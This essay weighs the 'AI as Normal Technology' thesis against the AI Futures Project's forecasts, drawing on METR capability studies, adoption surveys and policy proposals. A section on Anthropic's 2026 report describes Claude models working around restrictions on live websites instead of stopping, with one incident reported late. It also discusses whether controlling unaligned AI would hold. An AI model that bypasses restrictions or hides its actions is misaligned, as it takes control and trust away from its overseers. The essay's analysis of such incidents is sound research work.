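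METR's original plot showed the time horizon of the best models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The gains have been large in coding, one of the first skills the loop uses.

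METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Kapoor had reason not to be surprised, because he and Narayanan had run an experiment that summer with Peter Kirgis and others. They describe it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They took two unpublished AI papers and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

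The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and the reviewers rejected both papers outright. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped these ideas after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They also gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They finished with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

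Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and had already chosen a different approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge all this, and their own well-known position in the debate. At METR's doubling rate, the models they tested were also more than one doubling out of date by December. Still, the experiment tests the half of research that benchmarks miss, and its results fit with METR's.

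A lab may not need this half. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that improvement on checkable tasks alone can lead to explosive progress, but they leave open whether open-ended research is necessary for it. If a lab can get most of its progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping whatever raises the score, an AI with poor research taste might be enough. They also write that if the obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove, people should expect "dramatic returns to AI progress". In the guide, they had said that RSI was not a crux for them, but in later work they treat it as close to one, at least for the pace of progress inside the labs.

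### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan told Cotra that it would count heavily against the speed limit if skills learned in games or simulations carried over to open-ended tasks. He said the most convincing case would be if a company developed, mostly in a lab, a real-world ability such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. The weak results on judgement suggest that this transfer is still limited, so the evidence supports his view for now.

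Narayanan also said that a general assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift. Cotra specified an assistant good enough that he would want to use it, so Narayanan decides whether anyone has built one. He added that his evaluation would change significantly if even one application overcame the usual barriers of reliability, security, context and cost within a year or two. Coding is the obvious candidate, since people at the labs have largely stopped doing it by hand. He could fairly reply that coding was always the easy case, because a program can check the result and mistakes are simple to undo.

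In the condition closest to AI automating AI research, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the labs and finding AI systems with the authority of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He called that "really strong evidence" that would change his views on much of what they had discussed. METR's stay at Anthropic gave it a look inside fairly close to the one Cotra imagined, but its main finding is about speed, and a lab can double its pace while people still make every important decision. Outsiders cannot tell how far Anthropic has gone beyond that because the company redacted the most informative evidence.

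None of this work measures what happens to society. METR studied one company's models on tasks with clear answers, and faster research in a lab doesn't show that hospitals or courts will change any sooner. At this stage, Mowshowitz and Narayanan both expect rapid change inside the labs and a mostly familiar world outside, so the familiar world is poor evidence for either view. Narayanan expects the gap between the labs and the outside world to last for decades, while Mowshowitz thinks it will last until the labs have something that can take effect without waiting for customers to adopt it.

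## Does slow adoption keep advanced AI safe?

Mowshowitz had been willing to bet against Amodei's forecast about AI-written code. In September 2025 he estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. He still faulted himself for having hedged on what he now considered an easy prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap between those two figures, since AI can write code faster than companies learn to rely on it.

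Mowshowitz thought an Amazon without workers was no more plausible in 2035 than in 2030, unless the world had by then solved robotics and AGI and deployed both at full scale. He did not explain there how such advanced AI would avoid the usual delays in adoption. The AI Futures Project has made that argument at length.

### Cautious hospitals, impatient doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption delays the economic gains from AI but also gives people time to catch its dangers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that because the risks arise when AI is deployed, individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape what happens.

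"AI as Normal Technology" takes its evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, shows why caution makes sense. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

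The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A general chatbot can spread without an institution's approval because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often against company policy. The AI Futures Project also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

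Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how many people use a system, for how long and for what. On any given day, for example, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used the "thinking" models. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking for a second opinion is sensible, because even unreliable AI can catch errors.

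The 76% and 12% figures can't both describe the same habit, and neither shows that doctors let AI make their decisions. But the AI Futures Project is right that AI entered medicine without going through the institutions that were supposed to slow it down. Malpractice law still applies to a doctor who consults ChatGPT privately, but the hospital can't test the tool first.

The two sides also disagree about whether better AI would shorten the wait. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to safety limits on how fast companies could expand each round of road testing. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and argues that AI will need less data as it improves. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, but it does show that driving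 doesn't require twenty years of practice.

Learning to drive is only part of the wait, though, because someone also has to show that the car is safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless car is exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* million miles without a fatal crash is

e^(−*n*/100).

A company relying on road data would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its car was no worse than a human driver. Faster learning doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good argument wherever a regulator demands proof of safety, but the argument doesn't cover Grok, because nobody demanded such proof for it.

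### Who has to adopt it?

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI labs, the government and the military. The labs face little regulation and know their own models better than anyone. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

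Hours of use can also be a poor measure of influence. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI had plausibly helped set the rates, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it. But the AI Futures Project notes that an official could have got the rates from a chatbot in a single session.

Mowshowitz also claims that a lab with superintelligence could use it to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is much more speculative than the claim that labs will adopt their own AI quickly, because it assumes that AI can become far better than people at persuasion and politics, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

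The adoption figures for 2026 seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor. Fortune (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were spreading the way electricity did, with firms buying the technology long before they reorganize around it.

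We can't learn much about the labs from these surveys. The Census figure counts firms, so a lab where AI writes nearly all the code counts the same as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts. If five labs in a country with five million firms went from using no AI to complete automation, the national share would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points. The labs also avoid most of the usual delays, since they don't have to buy the tool or wait for a supplier to adapt it, and their staff already know how to use it.

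Attackers, too, can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A software company, for instance, can use AI to find and fix holes in its own code before criminals find them.

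But adoption matters again once the company has written the repair, because hospitals and water companies have to install it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions like these to move slowly. If criminals start using a new model within a week and the hospital takes a year to respond, slow adoption makes the hospital less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly recommend incentives for defenders to adopt AI, but this part of their safety plan requires overcoming the slowness that the rest of their argument predicts.

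### Anthropic's unintended actions

The claim that risk arises at deployment faced a small test in October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing or internal use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

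Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a model with access to live government websites has been deployed, even if its owner calls the exercise something else. They could add that Anthropic used an ordinary remedy that didn't require solving alignment first. It removed access the models didn't need, much as a security engineer would.

Their opponents could answer that the trouble began before any customer had decided whether to adopt the system. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system must perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone uses it for consequential decisions. A company's internal tests are supposed to be such a setting, but these tests had effects outside the company.

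Counting tests as deployment saves Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, but makes it less reassuring. Most of the people who might object to an AI product, such as buyers, insurers and courts, can do so only after a company releases it. Inside the lab, that decision belonged to the company whose models had misbehaved. There was also a two-month delay in detecting and reporting one of the incidents, which Philadelphia police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). The delay seems to have done little damage, but it would be much more serious with a model that was better at hiding what it had done.

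The incidents also bear on a disagreement about control. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human level, but expects it to fail against anything much more capable. It compares the problem to espionage. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that its own employees are working for Russia. Claude's workarounds show that a restriction on paper may not stop a model that is trying to finish a task, but they don't show that Claude was disloyal in this sense or that better restrictions would have failed.

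### Resilience or delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the resilience measures they recommend would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and requiring companies to report harmful incidents. They admit that others, such as encouraging open models and competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

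"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, or limiting how many people or countries can get powerful AI. It argues that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect every product built on it. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

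Its own plan is far more ambitious than anything in the resilience programme. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing labs to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on intelligence explosions, then spend a decade cautiously solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably support spreading power more widely.

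Kapoor and Narayanan would probably call the rest extraordinary, their word for interventions that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, or bypass the normal process of government. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification they want. A ban on intelligence explosions clearly has the first feature. The other two fit less well, because the ban would restrict the labs causing the danger, and a legislature could approve it in the ordinary way.

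Enforcement is a bigger problem. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and inspection, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, and say that rivals can match the best models within months. A pause by one country therefore looks fairly pointless, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project wants one that both the United States and China can verify.

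In September 2025, Mowshowitz argued that because AGI wouldn't arrive in the next few months, White House officials were planning as though it were certainly decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor's willingness to change course partly answers this objection, but a government that starts preparing only when the course changes may have very little time.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres and tech companies. They also wanted independent auditors to examine advanced systems during training, stronger protection for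 whistleblowers, and enough expertise in government to follow what the labs are doing.

In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that things "would not be normal at all" if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The group defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think building it would require slow learning from the real world. But their answer to the danger now depends on strong AGI arriving slowly as well as on slow adoption of ordinary AI.

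Part of the shared view is already out of date. The group expected that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, in a post with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan described mounting evidence that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

Both sides also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a lab's AI improves rapidly without the public knowing. Surveys of ordinary firms would not detect one, so governments would need information from inside the labs. The group wants the public to learn quickly about test results and safety incidents, but leaves open what a government should do if it finds that one has begun.
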